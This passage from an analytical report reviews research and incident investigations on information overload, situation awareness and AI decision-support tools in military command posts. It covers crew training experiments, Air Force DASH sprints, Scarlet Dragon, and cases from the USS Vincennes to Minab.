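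Other evidence helps only if people stop to consider it. In Bolstad and Endsley's first experiment, the three sensors disagreed on a third of the aircraft, yet intelligence officers spent no more time on these than on the rest. When the most reliable sensor contradicted the other two, the officers were right less than 60 per cent of the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since the best available guess was often wrong. But the officers handled missing readings quite differently from conflicting ones. If the most reliable sensor was blank, they followed the other two and did not seem to consider that it might have disagreed.

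### Speaking before being asked

Training can change what crew members tell one another without changing their screens. In the early 1990s Elliot Entin, Daniel Serfaty and colleagues at the firm Alphatech developed a course to do this for the US Navy, which had begun to study decisions under stress after the incidents involving the warships *Stark* and *Vincennes*. They theorized that crews can ask for what they need when load is light, but that good crews switch to implicit coordination as load rises. Each member then anticipates what the others need and sends it unprompted. Researchers call this pushing information, and they call asking for it pulling.

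Pushing a fact takes one message, while a request and its answer take two. On this simple count, pushing reduces traffic only when recipients would otherwise have asked for more than half of what they get, so the sender has to know a good deal about the recipient's job. Suppose crew members push 100 facts in an hour. If the recipients would have asked for 70 of them, pushing saves 40 messages, because asking would have taken 140. If they would have asked for only 20, asking would have taken 40 messages, and pushing adds 60. The count leaves out delay, which is a further argument for pushing anything urgent.

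Five of the six best-scoring pairs in Bolstad and Endsley's first experiment relied on pushing. Their intelligence officers identified every aircraft as it appeared and mostly ignored the commanders' requests, which kept the officers very busy and left the commanders bored. Pushing worked because the screen never showed more than six aircraft, and Bolstad and Endsley expected it to stop working with more.

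The Navy tried the course in an experiment called TACT. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports that sixty officers took part in crews of five. Each crew ran the air defence of a simulated cruiser in the Arabian Gulf, where friendly, neutral and hostile contacts were hard to tell apart. Each crew faced one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before training and another of each afterwards. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analyses observers' ratings of the crews.

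A third of the crews received no significant training in between. Another third learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt to it, for example by helping an overloaded colleague. They also watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised on the simulator. The final third took the same course, but the experimenters also prompted each crew's leader every three minutes to give a short situation report over the network. Members learned to use these reports. Once they knew how the leader saw the situation, they needed to mention only what did not fit that view.

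Observers rated performance and teamwork from 1 to 7.

| Training | Performance before | Performance after | Gain in performance | Gain in teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Coordination | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Coordination and leader's briefs | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Green found significant differences between the three groups in both performance (p = .011) and teamwork (p = .008) after adjusting for the crews' starting scores. A gain of 0.7 or 0.8 points on a seven-point scale is large enough to matter, and the course that produced it seems to have been short.

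The experiment provides much less evidence about the briefs. Crews with briefs gained only 0.12 points more than crews with the course alone, and Green did not test that difference. The crews with briefs also started more than a point higher, which left them less room to improve. Adjusting for this with the slope from Green's analysis raises the apparent benefit of the briefs to about 0.6 points, but with so few crews, chance could still produce a difference that size. The 0.7-point advantage of the course alone over no training is also just within the range that chance could produce. The clear result is that crews with both the course and the briefs did better than crews with neither.

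Even that result has problems. Green's tests treated each crew's low-stress and high-stress scenarios as independent, which makes 12 crews look like 24. The crews worked at two naval schools with different observers, and the scores followed different patterns at each. At one school, the crews that would receive briefs had far higher ratings than the others before any training. Observers also almost certainly noticed which leaders gave a report every three minutes. Alphatech's staff helped to run the experiment, which tested their own course, and the teamwork scale covered skills the course taught, such as backing up colleagues. None of these ratings measured what crew members knew.

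Serfaty reports that the training helped especially under high stress, and links the improvement to a large change in how crews communicated. Green found no significant effect of stress on either set of ratings. In Green's graphs, crews that had the course without briefs gained more in the low-stress scenarios than in the high-stress ones, while those with briefs gained equally in both. Green suggests that the leader's reports may have kept busy crews attending to the same contacts, though the difference could easily be noise. The evidence is mixed for Serfaty's claim about high stress, which is the claim most relevant to overload.

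Besides teaching people to anticipate one another, instructors can use perturbation training, which *Training adaptive teams* (2010) recommends. They disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating so that it practices finding another. This would suit a command post that expects to lose its network or its AI software during a battle.

### Software as a crew member

A language model or software agent that raises alerts and sends summaries is in a sense pushing information to the crew, but it may be unable to identify what the crew needs. In *Team Situation Awareness Within the Context of Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) studied crews of three, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who exchanged typed messages while flying a simulated drone to photograph targets. The pilot was a computer model of human cognition in some crews, a novice in others, and an experimenter who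 was expert at coordinating in others.

Crews with the synthetic pilot pushed and pulled less information than all-human crews. Crews that pushed more information had better team SA, measured by how they dealt with unexpected obstacles in a mission, and performed better. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the theory behind TACT. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reported in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that crews with a synthetic pilot did as well overall as crews of novices but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the expert experimenter did better than either.

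The human members, like the software, sent less information. People who work with a machine may stop volunteering information because they doubt that the machine can use it. A command post could lose information this way even if its software worked perfectly, because what one officer tells another also informs the people who overhear or read it.

That pilot was a much cruder partner than today's language models and had trouble with messages that a person would understand at once. A modern model could probably hold the conversation, but it might send too many messages because writing them takes almost no effort. A busy human intelligence officer sends only what seems worth the effort. This is a rough but useful filter, and software needs some other way to limit what it sends.

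### Could software write the brief?

An AI system could easily produce a situation report every three minutes without missing one, and it could draw on more reports than the leader has read. If the brief worked by keeping a crew's facts up to date, an AI-written one might work as well or better.

The TACT leaders, however, gave their own assessment. From the report, the crew learned which contacts worried the leader, and therefore what to send and what to leave out. A software summary of the same sensor feeds would contain the contacts but not the leader's view of them. Crew members might even mistake the summary for the leader's view and anticipate the wrong needs. Composing the report may also have helped the leaders, through the generation effect.

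Subordinates in an army command post also brief their commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two kinds of brief. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission. Both give the commander a chance to find misunderstandings before anyone acts on them. If software writes the subordinate's brief, a correct restatement no longer shows that the subordinate has understood. Madison and colleagues expect AI to change how staffs establish this sort of understanding. They sketch notional systems for commanders but do not test them.

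Green warned that a leader's report may discourage people from speaking up when they disagree, and recommended telling crews that its purpose is not to suppress their input. It is hard to guess whether an AI-written brief would make this better or worse. A junior officer may find it easier to contradict software than a superior, but the professional pilots in the automation bias experiment did not contradict it very often.

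No published experiment seems to compare an AI-written brief with a leader's own, but one would not be difficult to run. Some crews would hear the leader's brief, some would receive a summary written by software, and some would receive a software draft that the leader had corrected. The experimenters would stop the simulation and ask each member which contact the leader considered most dangerous, and why. They would also give some briefs a mistake that only one crew member had the information to catch, and count how often that person pointed it out.

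## Exercises with military staffs

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and many used students or novices. Exercises are a better guide to what happens in a command post because they last for days and participants do the jobs they trained for, with real colleagues and on military systems. However, nobody repeats an exercise with half as much information to see what changes, so exercises can show that two things occur together but rarely why.

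### Two weeks at Fort Leavenworth

*Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2016) reports an exercise that tested whether better networks lead people to share more information, and whether sharing improves their situation awareness (SA). The idea that they do has guided a great deal of military spending.

The exercise took place at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas and involved 213 people, including the staffs of a division and two brigades. One brigade was British and took part from Warminster in England. Nearly all the participants were serving soldiers and officers with staff experience. For two weeks they responded to simulated events such as roadside bombs, demonstrations and threats to polling stations.

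Computers logged the sender, recipient and time of 19,168 emails, but the researchers did not have the contents. The average of about 90 emails per person over two weeks would not overload anyone, but the email was very unevenly spread, and the staff also had telephones, chat rooms, maps and video. About 31 per cent of the staff accounted for 80 per cent of the outgoing links, where a link means that one person emailed another at least once. The researchers did not measure workload, so nobody knows which participants, if any, had more than they could handle.

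The researchers measured situation awareness objectively. Twice a day, the exercise stopped and a SAGAT quiz appeared on the screens of the division and brigade staffs. It had about eight questions, such as whether the unit had troops in contact with the enemy, where the last call for artillery fire had come from, and what kind of target the enemy would attack in the next two hours. The researchers chose the questions with the planner who had scheduled the events, and experts tracked what happened in each unit's area to establish the right answers.

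### Who writes to whom

People email each other for many reasons unrelated to SA. They write to colleagues in their own section, reply to people who have written to them, and get drawn into exchanges between people they already deal with. Comparing quiz scores with email counts would therefore be misleading, so Buchler and colleagues used an exponential random graph model. It estimates how each factor affects the likelihood that one person emails another, holding the other factors constant, by comparing the actual network with others that could have formed among the same people. The model covered 89 people from the three staffs.

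Each influence appears as a change in the log-odds of a link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer has a 20 per cent chance of writing to a particular colleague. The odds are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the coefficient for the sender's SA is −0.1 per correct answer, one more correct answer multiplies the odds by

e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90,

and the chance of a link falls to about 18 per cent.

In the first week, SA was not significantly related to incoming or outgoing links. In the second week, people with higher SA received email from more colleagues and sent it to fewer. People with very different SA scores were also less likely to write to each other.

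Buchler and colleagues summarise this as a link between "increased email output" and lower SA, but these results concern the number of colleagues someone wrote to, not the number of messages. An officer who sent a hundred emails to one person would have had only one outgoing link, although people who sent more emails did tend to write to more people. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each week and do not report a test of the difference between them, so the pattern may have developed during the exercise, or it may have been present throughout but too weak to detect in the first week.

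The people who received email from the most colleagues knew more, although they should have known less if overload were simply a matter of receiving too much.

### Which came first

Because the model compares people who differ in SA, it cannot show whether writing to many colleagues lowers SA, low SA makes people write to many colleagues, or something else causes both. Buchler and colleagues give several explanations that fit the coefficients. Writing emails may take attention away from the battle. The senders may have been absorbed in one problem and lost track of the rest. People who knew little may have sent requests for information to people who knew more.

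The contents of the emails would help to separate these explanations, because a request for information looks different from a finished report. Their timing would help too. A drop in an officer's scores after a burst of sending would suggest that sending lowered the scores, while a burst after a bad score would suggest the reverse. But the contractor that ran the quizzes gave the researchers only combined scores for each week.

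The scoring may have produced some of the pattern. Everyone got the same questions, whatever their job. A logistics officer who wrote to every unit about fuel could be doing the job well without knowing what the latest detainees had been doing before their capture. Unanswered questions also counted as wrong, so a busy officer who skipped half the quiz to get back to work would appear to have poor SA.

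The finding that people with similar SA wrote to each other has the same weakness. It could mean that uninformed people mostly wrote to each other, which would be a serious problem in a command post. But people in the same brigade also experience the same events, which could give them similar SA scores. The researchers describe a model term for a person's section, such as intelligence or logistics, but none for the brigade or division.

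Buchler and colleagues say their result supports the target-hunting experiments, which some of the same researchers ran. They summarize those experiments as showing that more information lowered self-rated SA and worsened performance, but the experiments found no significant loss of speed from extra information. The exercise is better evidence than those self-ratings in one respect, because it used questions with known answers. Still, the result is a correlation from one exercise and does not show that sharing information reduces SA.

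An account from a US Army division headquarters suggests that information overload and loss of situation awareness may each cause the other. In *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation*, Pawlak (2025) describes a year as a battle captain, an officer who helps to run current operations, in the 101st Airborne Division. Within hours of the start of an exercise, staff began creating new chat rooms to reduce the confusion. In one exercise, a single radio operator had to monitor more than 20 rooms. People did not know which room to use, so they posted irrelevant material in many of them, and important casualty and weapons figures got lost.

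Headquarters staff who wanted a clearer picture then joined the chat rooms of the units below them and sent those units many questions. Operations officers who should have been planning the next 24 hours spent their time answering them. This left the units less able to do the analysis that headquarters needed from them. Pawlak writes, "we actually impeded our own understanding of the battlespace".

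If that is right, low SA leads to more messages, which lower SA further. A person in this cycle would look just like the people in the Fort Leavenworth data who wrote to many colleagues and knew little.

The division also used the Maven Smart System, but its shared map did not solve the problem. Each section added its own graphics, layers and folders until the map was hard to navigate, and commanders at briefings had to wait while someone clicked through the layers. Pawlak preferred older remedies, such as a fixed plan for who reports what and when. In one successful case, the personnel and logistics sections combined their figures to tell the commander whether a unit could still do its task.

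This is one officer's recollection, and nobody measured situation awareness before or after these changes. Pawlak also accepts that yearly staff turnover and inexperience may explain some of the problems. But the account gives a sequence of events, which the email study could not provide. A headquarters could check the account by counting how many questions it sends to its units and measuring how long the units take to answer.

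### Six thousand answers in an hour

The US Air Force has tested software that produces the options in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, companies and air battle managers build and try out tools for a single kind of decision. After the first sprint, in April 2025, a colonel said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time", but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) gives no figures.

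DASH 2, held that summer in Las Vegas, focused on choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. Seven teams, six of them from industry, watched crews do this unaided and then spent two weeks building software to help. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

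That is about 300 solutions per problem from each tool. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours. The official summary does not include how many solutions anyone examined or who decided which were valid.

Perhaps nobody needed to read all 6,000. A tool can work through hundreds of possibilities and show the operator the three it ranks highest, as a chess program does with moves. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, similarly argues that exploring many plans and carrying out few keeps options open if the situation changes. This is reasonable, but the operator's workload then depends on the three options shown, and the quality of the decision depends on how the software ranked the rest. The total of 6,000 is a poor measure of either.

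Another account of the same trial gives much smaller numbers. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, said that the software produced 10 courses of action (COAs) in roughly 8 seconds, while operators produced three in 16 minutes. That is just over three times as many COAs, not 30 times as many. The two figures may refer to different tools or problems, or one may count everything the software generated and the other only what it showed to operators. It is therefore unclear how much extra material the crews had to deal with.

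The general also said that the machine's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of mistake was to choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The War Zone reported these remarks under the headline *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, but it does not quote the general using the word "hallucinations". The word usually means that a language model has made something up, whereas here the software seems to have left out a relevant fact. Such an omission may be harder to spot because everything in the recommendation is true. To catch it, an operator has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like at the target.

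According to the official summary, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, a tool that gave 300 recommendations per problem would give 90 invalid ones. Looking at several options may not protect an operator from these, because they can share a fault. If the errors were independent, the chance that three options were all invalid would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. But if the tool ignores cloud, every option that uses an infrared weapon has the same fault on a cloudy day.

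The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. The U.S. Department of War says these data confirm that AI can speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process", but it gives no workload scores and does not mention situation awareness.

### Plans in under a minute

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action (COAs), which had to account for fuel, routes, timing and risk. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

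The gap is large, but it is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and chose problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data.

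People and software got the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. According to Ohlund, the people were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts when they needed them, whereas "the computer does not forget". But the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Nobody seems to have done the same for the operators. Some of the gap between people and software might disappear if the operators could look up a missile's range in a well-designed table instead of remembering it.

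The 48 per cent figure therefore partly reflects what happens when people have to absorb too much unfamiliar information in too little time. It is a useful example of overload, but a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff plans. It also supports the case for software, because staffs face unfamiliar problems in war too, and a tool that stores every missile's range would be valuable then.

Officers can use the time saved in producing plans to check them. If the software takes one minute and an officer needs six to check a plan properly, the officer can check three plans in the 19 minutes that people took to write their own. Checking a fourth would make the process slower than before, although the officer may end up with a better plan. If the officer accepts the first plan unchecked, the process takes one minute, and its safety depends entirely on the software.

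Checking also becomes harder to sustain as the software improves. If 48 per cent of plans are valid, an officer finds a fault in about every other one. If 97 per cent are valid, only about one plan in 33 has a fault, and an officer who spends six minutes on each plan would need more than three hours, on average, to find one. The commander is much better off with the more accurate tool, but the officer has less reason to expect that the next check will find anything. Earlier experiments found that people trust automation too much under these conditions.

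Ohlund said that the team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley defines hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which would seem to include the 3 per cent of the best tool's plans that failed the test. The organisers probably meant invented facts. The trial also did little to show whether developers had fixed the problem with cloud, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

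Operators trusted the tools more as the trial went on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. An officer must understand a plan to complete it, so working from a partial plan may preserve more SA than approving a finished one. But Henley gives no SA or workload scores for DASH 3, and no figures for the quality of the plans after people had worked on them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing COAs is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

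### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about AI and staff numbers comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that in 2023 and 2024 a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led war that began in 2003. Press articles and think tanks have since repeated the comparison.

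If the two cells had the same output, each person in the smaller one produced 100 times as much. But the passage that CSIS quotes from the brief does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled, the time taken for each, or both. One cell was fighting a war and the other was in an exercise, where mistakes kill nobody and the organisers control how many targets appear. The head counts may also not cover the same work, because engineers who keep the software running and analysts elsewhere who check its detections contribute to the result even if they do not belong to the cell.

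If the comparison is fair, each target now gets about a hundredth of the human time it got in 2003. However, much of the time in 2003 probably went on assembling data. If the share was 97 per cent, as Drew Cukor recalled, the 2,000 people did only as much analysis as 60 could do full time. A cell of 20 would then do a third as much human analysis for each target, even if software gathered all the data.

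Cukor's figure is rough, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the calculation shows that saving clerical work may not explain the whole reduction. The rest would have to come from software doing some of the analysis, or from people doing less of it. The published comparison does not show which, and it includes no measure of the cell's SA or the number of targets it got wrong.

The corps wanted to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, an "ultimate goal" that Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes from the brief. The headline refers to targets instead of decisions, although a single target may require several decisions. For a cell of 20, the goal works out at 50 decisions per person an hour, or 72 seconds per decision if only one person looks at each. If a second person has to check every decision, each person has 36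 seconds per decision. Some of the decisions would be trivial, but a cell that reached this goal would have very little time to notice that the software had left something out.

### What operators say

Senior officers often say that their people are overloaded. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who helps to run the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators in real time. Trevithick (2026) reports the remark in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, an article on plans for fighter pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that will send them still more data. Army leaders made a similar complaint about battlefield sensors in Business Insider's *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data*, and their answer was an AI system to sort the data. Modern War Institute's *Data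 Defeat* warns, however, that the Army's new command and control system may itself overwhelm company commanders.

These statements show that the concern is widespread, but they are weak evidence of how much people know. The generals were describing other people's workload, and those who buy technology have a professional reason to describe problems that technology could solve.

For their master's thesis, *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) interviewed five radar operators, three familiar with airborne systems and two with surface-based ones, and watched them demonstrate their tasks. The operators spent most of their time and effort adjusting the sensors and the display, watching for activity and judging what it meant, and they had to attend to many things at once. One said that advanced tasks are ordinary tasks that "escalate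 and become more serious".

All five described their purpose, in one way or another, as finding anomalies. To do this they had to know what a normal picture looks like, which they had learned from long experience. AI that shows operators only unusual tracks would save them effort, but a new operator who never sees the routine ones may not learn what normal looks like and may be unable to tell when the software has missed something. An experienced operator might lose much less.

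The five operators all worked for Saab, the Swedish company that makes the systems. According to the thesis, these systems could give operators more information than they can process, but the interviews were meant to map operators' tasks and don't establish how often this happens.

A larger group of users rated PRAETORIAN, a system that a European research project built to protect ports, hospitals, power plants and other infrastructure from combined cyber and physical attacks. It brings together alerts from many sensors, predicts how damage at one site will affect others, and recommends a response. In one scenario, attackers take over a hydropower plant and the system warns that a hospital downstream may flood. *A human factor–centric validation of a security management system* (Piekert, Stelkens-Kobsch et al., 2025) reports ratings from 24 staff of organisations that run such infrastructure,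 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the system | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Will enhance my SA | 4.13 | 0.45 |
| Helps to obtain a complete picture | 4.25 | 0.61 |
| Provides helpful decision support | 4.04 | 0.62 |
| Provides the information I need | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| Displays too much information | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| Is user-friendly | 3.00 | 1.18 |

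The ratings are only weak evidence that users felt overloaded while also feeling well informed. Both can be true, since a screen can contain everything an operator needs along with a lot that gets in the way. But the average for "too much information" is barely above the neutral value of 3. With 24 people and this much disagreement, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 3.5, so the group as a whole may not have agreed with the statement. Opinions on this question were much more divided than those on SA. Some users may have found the display cluttered while others wanted more on it. In discussions afterwards, participants asked for extra sensors and a weather forecast as well as for filters.

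The high SA ratings are even weaker evidence than ordinary self-ratings, because participants were predicting that the system would improve their SA, not rating how well they had understood a situation while using it. Most made this prediction after watching developers demonstrate the system in a web conference. They had no training beyond a morning's introduction, and some people in one of the four exercises saw only a recording because of a strike. Nobody asked them questions with known answers or compared them with a group using their existing tools.

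Piekert and colleagues counted a favourable statement as a success if its average rating was at least 3, so "user-friendly" passed with a neutral score. They judged that the system only partly achieved its aim of avoiding overload, and suggested that training might help. They also recommended realistic simulations in which operators use the finished system themselves and researchers record the operators' response times. Adding a quiz like the one at Fort Leavenworth would test whether the people who expect a more complete picture of the situation get one.

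## Investigations of failures in operation

After a fatal mistake, investigators can recover radio recordings, chat logs and radar tapes, and question the people involved. They can often establish what a screen showed at a given second and what the crew did next. Exercises, where mistakes are not fatal, rarely yield that much detail about a failure.

A case report can establish a sequence of events but not how often that sequence occurs. Investigators rarely examine busy shifts on which a crew missed a message without consequence. If 80 per cent of fatal errors happened on shifts with too many messages, that would be no evidence that overload causes errors if 80 per cent of all shifts had too many messages. A report also cannot show what the same crew would have done with half as many messages.

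Hindsight also distorts investigations. Suppose a staff receives 3,000 messages in an eight-hour shift, or about six a minute, and three of them bear on a mistake it is about to make. An investigator who knows about the mistake can search for those three and read them in a minute, but the staff had to pick them out without knowing what the mistake would be. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) found in an experiment that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended thought the ending had been more predictable than people who did not know it did, even when asked to ignore what they knew. Investigators therefore cannot conclude much from a missed message until they have established how it looked beside the others at the time.

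Nobody used probes to measure the crews' situation awareness (SA) in the cases below, so judgements about which level of SA failed are most reliable where a recording shows what information the system held and what people said about it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare the crew's accounts with data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded on tape.

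According to the tapes, the airliner climbed throughout its flight, stayed inside a commercial air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. It was at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. Yet several people in the combat information centre, the room from which the captain directs the ship in combat, recalled reports of an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

The mistake seems to have begun with the equipment that reads aircraft identification codes. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian air force also used. An operator pointed the equipment at the airliner near the runway but did not move the listening window as the plane flew away. The equipment then briefly picked up a military code, apparently from another aircraft at the airfield. A petty officer looked for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late, in a list of airline schedules and missed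 it.

Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once crew members had heard "F-14", at least one of them seems to have reported figures that fitted an attack, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reason to expect an attack because the ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, intelligence had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* a year earlier.

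The displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display, remember it, and compare it with a later one. The captain decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and was also directing the fight with the gunboats for much of that time.

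Altitude is a matter of perception (level 1), so the failure began there. If the aircraft had been a descending fighter, the captain's understanding (level 2) and forecast of an attack (level 3) would have been reasonable. The frigate USS *Sides*, which was not in combat, also tracked the airliner, and its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. This fits the idea that the gun battle used up attention aboard the *Vincennes*, though the two captains also differed in other ways.

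The investigation found that expectation was the main cause, with stress and the presentation of information contributing. It did not find that the crew had trusted automation too much. Fogarty thought that a captain who had relied only on the system's data might not have fired. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway (1992) proposed a different source for the word "descending". The data link between the ships had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was losing height. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received a true answer about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the crew distorted the data less than Fogarty thought, and its presentation was more to blame.

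### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Both Tornado crew members and the Hornet's pilot died. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and can recommend an engagement or carry one out automatically.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's Board of Inquiry (2004), the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and did not reflect the threat in Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because a power failure had disabled its identification equipment and the crew had received no warning.

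The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire on a symbol labelled as a missile heading towards them. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little else to check the label against. The Board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had covered generic threats and not how to spot false alarms. It thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

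The operators correctly perceived what was on the screen (level 1), but the screen was wrong. In the Hornet's case, US Central Command found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The operators also lacked the information they needed to understand what they were looking at (level 2). More data, such as the return routes of friendly aircraft, would have helped, so this was close to the opposite of information overload.

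In a 2005 report on the Patriot system's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each attack.

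At that ratio, even a very good classifier is unsafe to trust. If it mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. (The error rate is invented, and one sortie may pass several radars, which gives them more chances to get it wrong.)

Investigators found excessive trust in automation, poor identification equipment, and weak links between batteries and the wider air picture. Operators had no quick way to tell how likely the system's label was to be right, and waiting could also be dangerous. A crew that takes another 30 seconds to study a real anti-radiation missile may be killed and its radar destroyed.

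### The Uruzgan convoy, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours, and the people watching mistook the civilians inside for Taliban fighters. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, found that the attack had killed as many as 23 people and injured 12.

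The Predator's crew flew the aircraft from Nevada and watched its video feed. In Florida, video analysts known as screeners watched the same feed and typed their observations into a chat room. An American special forces captain in Uruzgan had to decide whether the vehicles were a threat. The captain could not see the video and depended on what the crew reported by radio.

When the screeners reported seeing children, crew members doubted them and complained that they were quicker to call out children than rifles, according to a transcript of the crew's conversation used by the journalist David Cloud (2011) in *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy*. In the messages that followed, the children were described as adolescents, whom the ground force could regard as possible fighters. A crew member took the travellers' stop to pray as a sign that they were Taliban, and observers thought the convoy might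 be trying to outflank the American troops when it turned away from them.

McHale blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew. The report also found that command posts at two levels above the captain had functioned poorly and had not supplied the analysis that would have shown the convoy was harmless. Air Force and Army officials told Shanker and Richtel (2011), in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, that overload was an underlying cause, because the crew had to watch the video while keeping up with dozens of chat and radio exchanges.

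The transcript only partly supports overload as an explanation. Expectation explains more of what the crew members said to one another. They read the reports of children, discussed them and argued them away. Overload would explain the failure well if the reports had scrolled past unread. It could still have made the crew more likely to dismiss them, because a busy crew may have less capacity to reconsider a first impression, but this crew also had hours to follow a single convoy.

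The crew perceived most of what was visible (level 1) but misread what it meant (level 2). The screeners understood one vital fact better, but it did not reach the captain intact. This was a failure of team SA that would have been hard to fix by giving the crew more or fewer messages. Letting the captain hear from the screeners directly might have helped, but it would have given the captain another person to listen to in the middle of a ground operation.

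### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

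The evidence for this case is weaker than for the older ones. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so most of the known sequence of events comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, and some of them had reputations to protect.

Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) relayed CNN's description of satellite images of the site from several years. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. In images from December 2025, people appeared to be playing in the school's yard.

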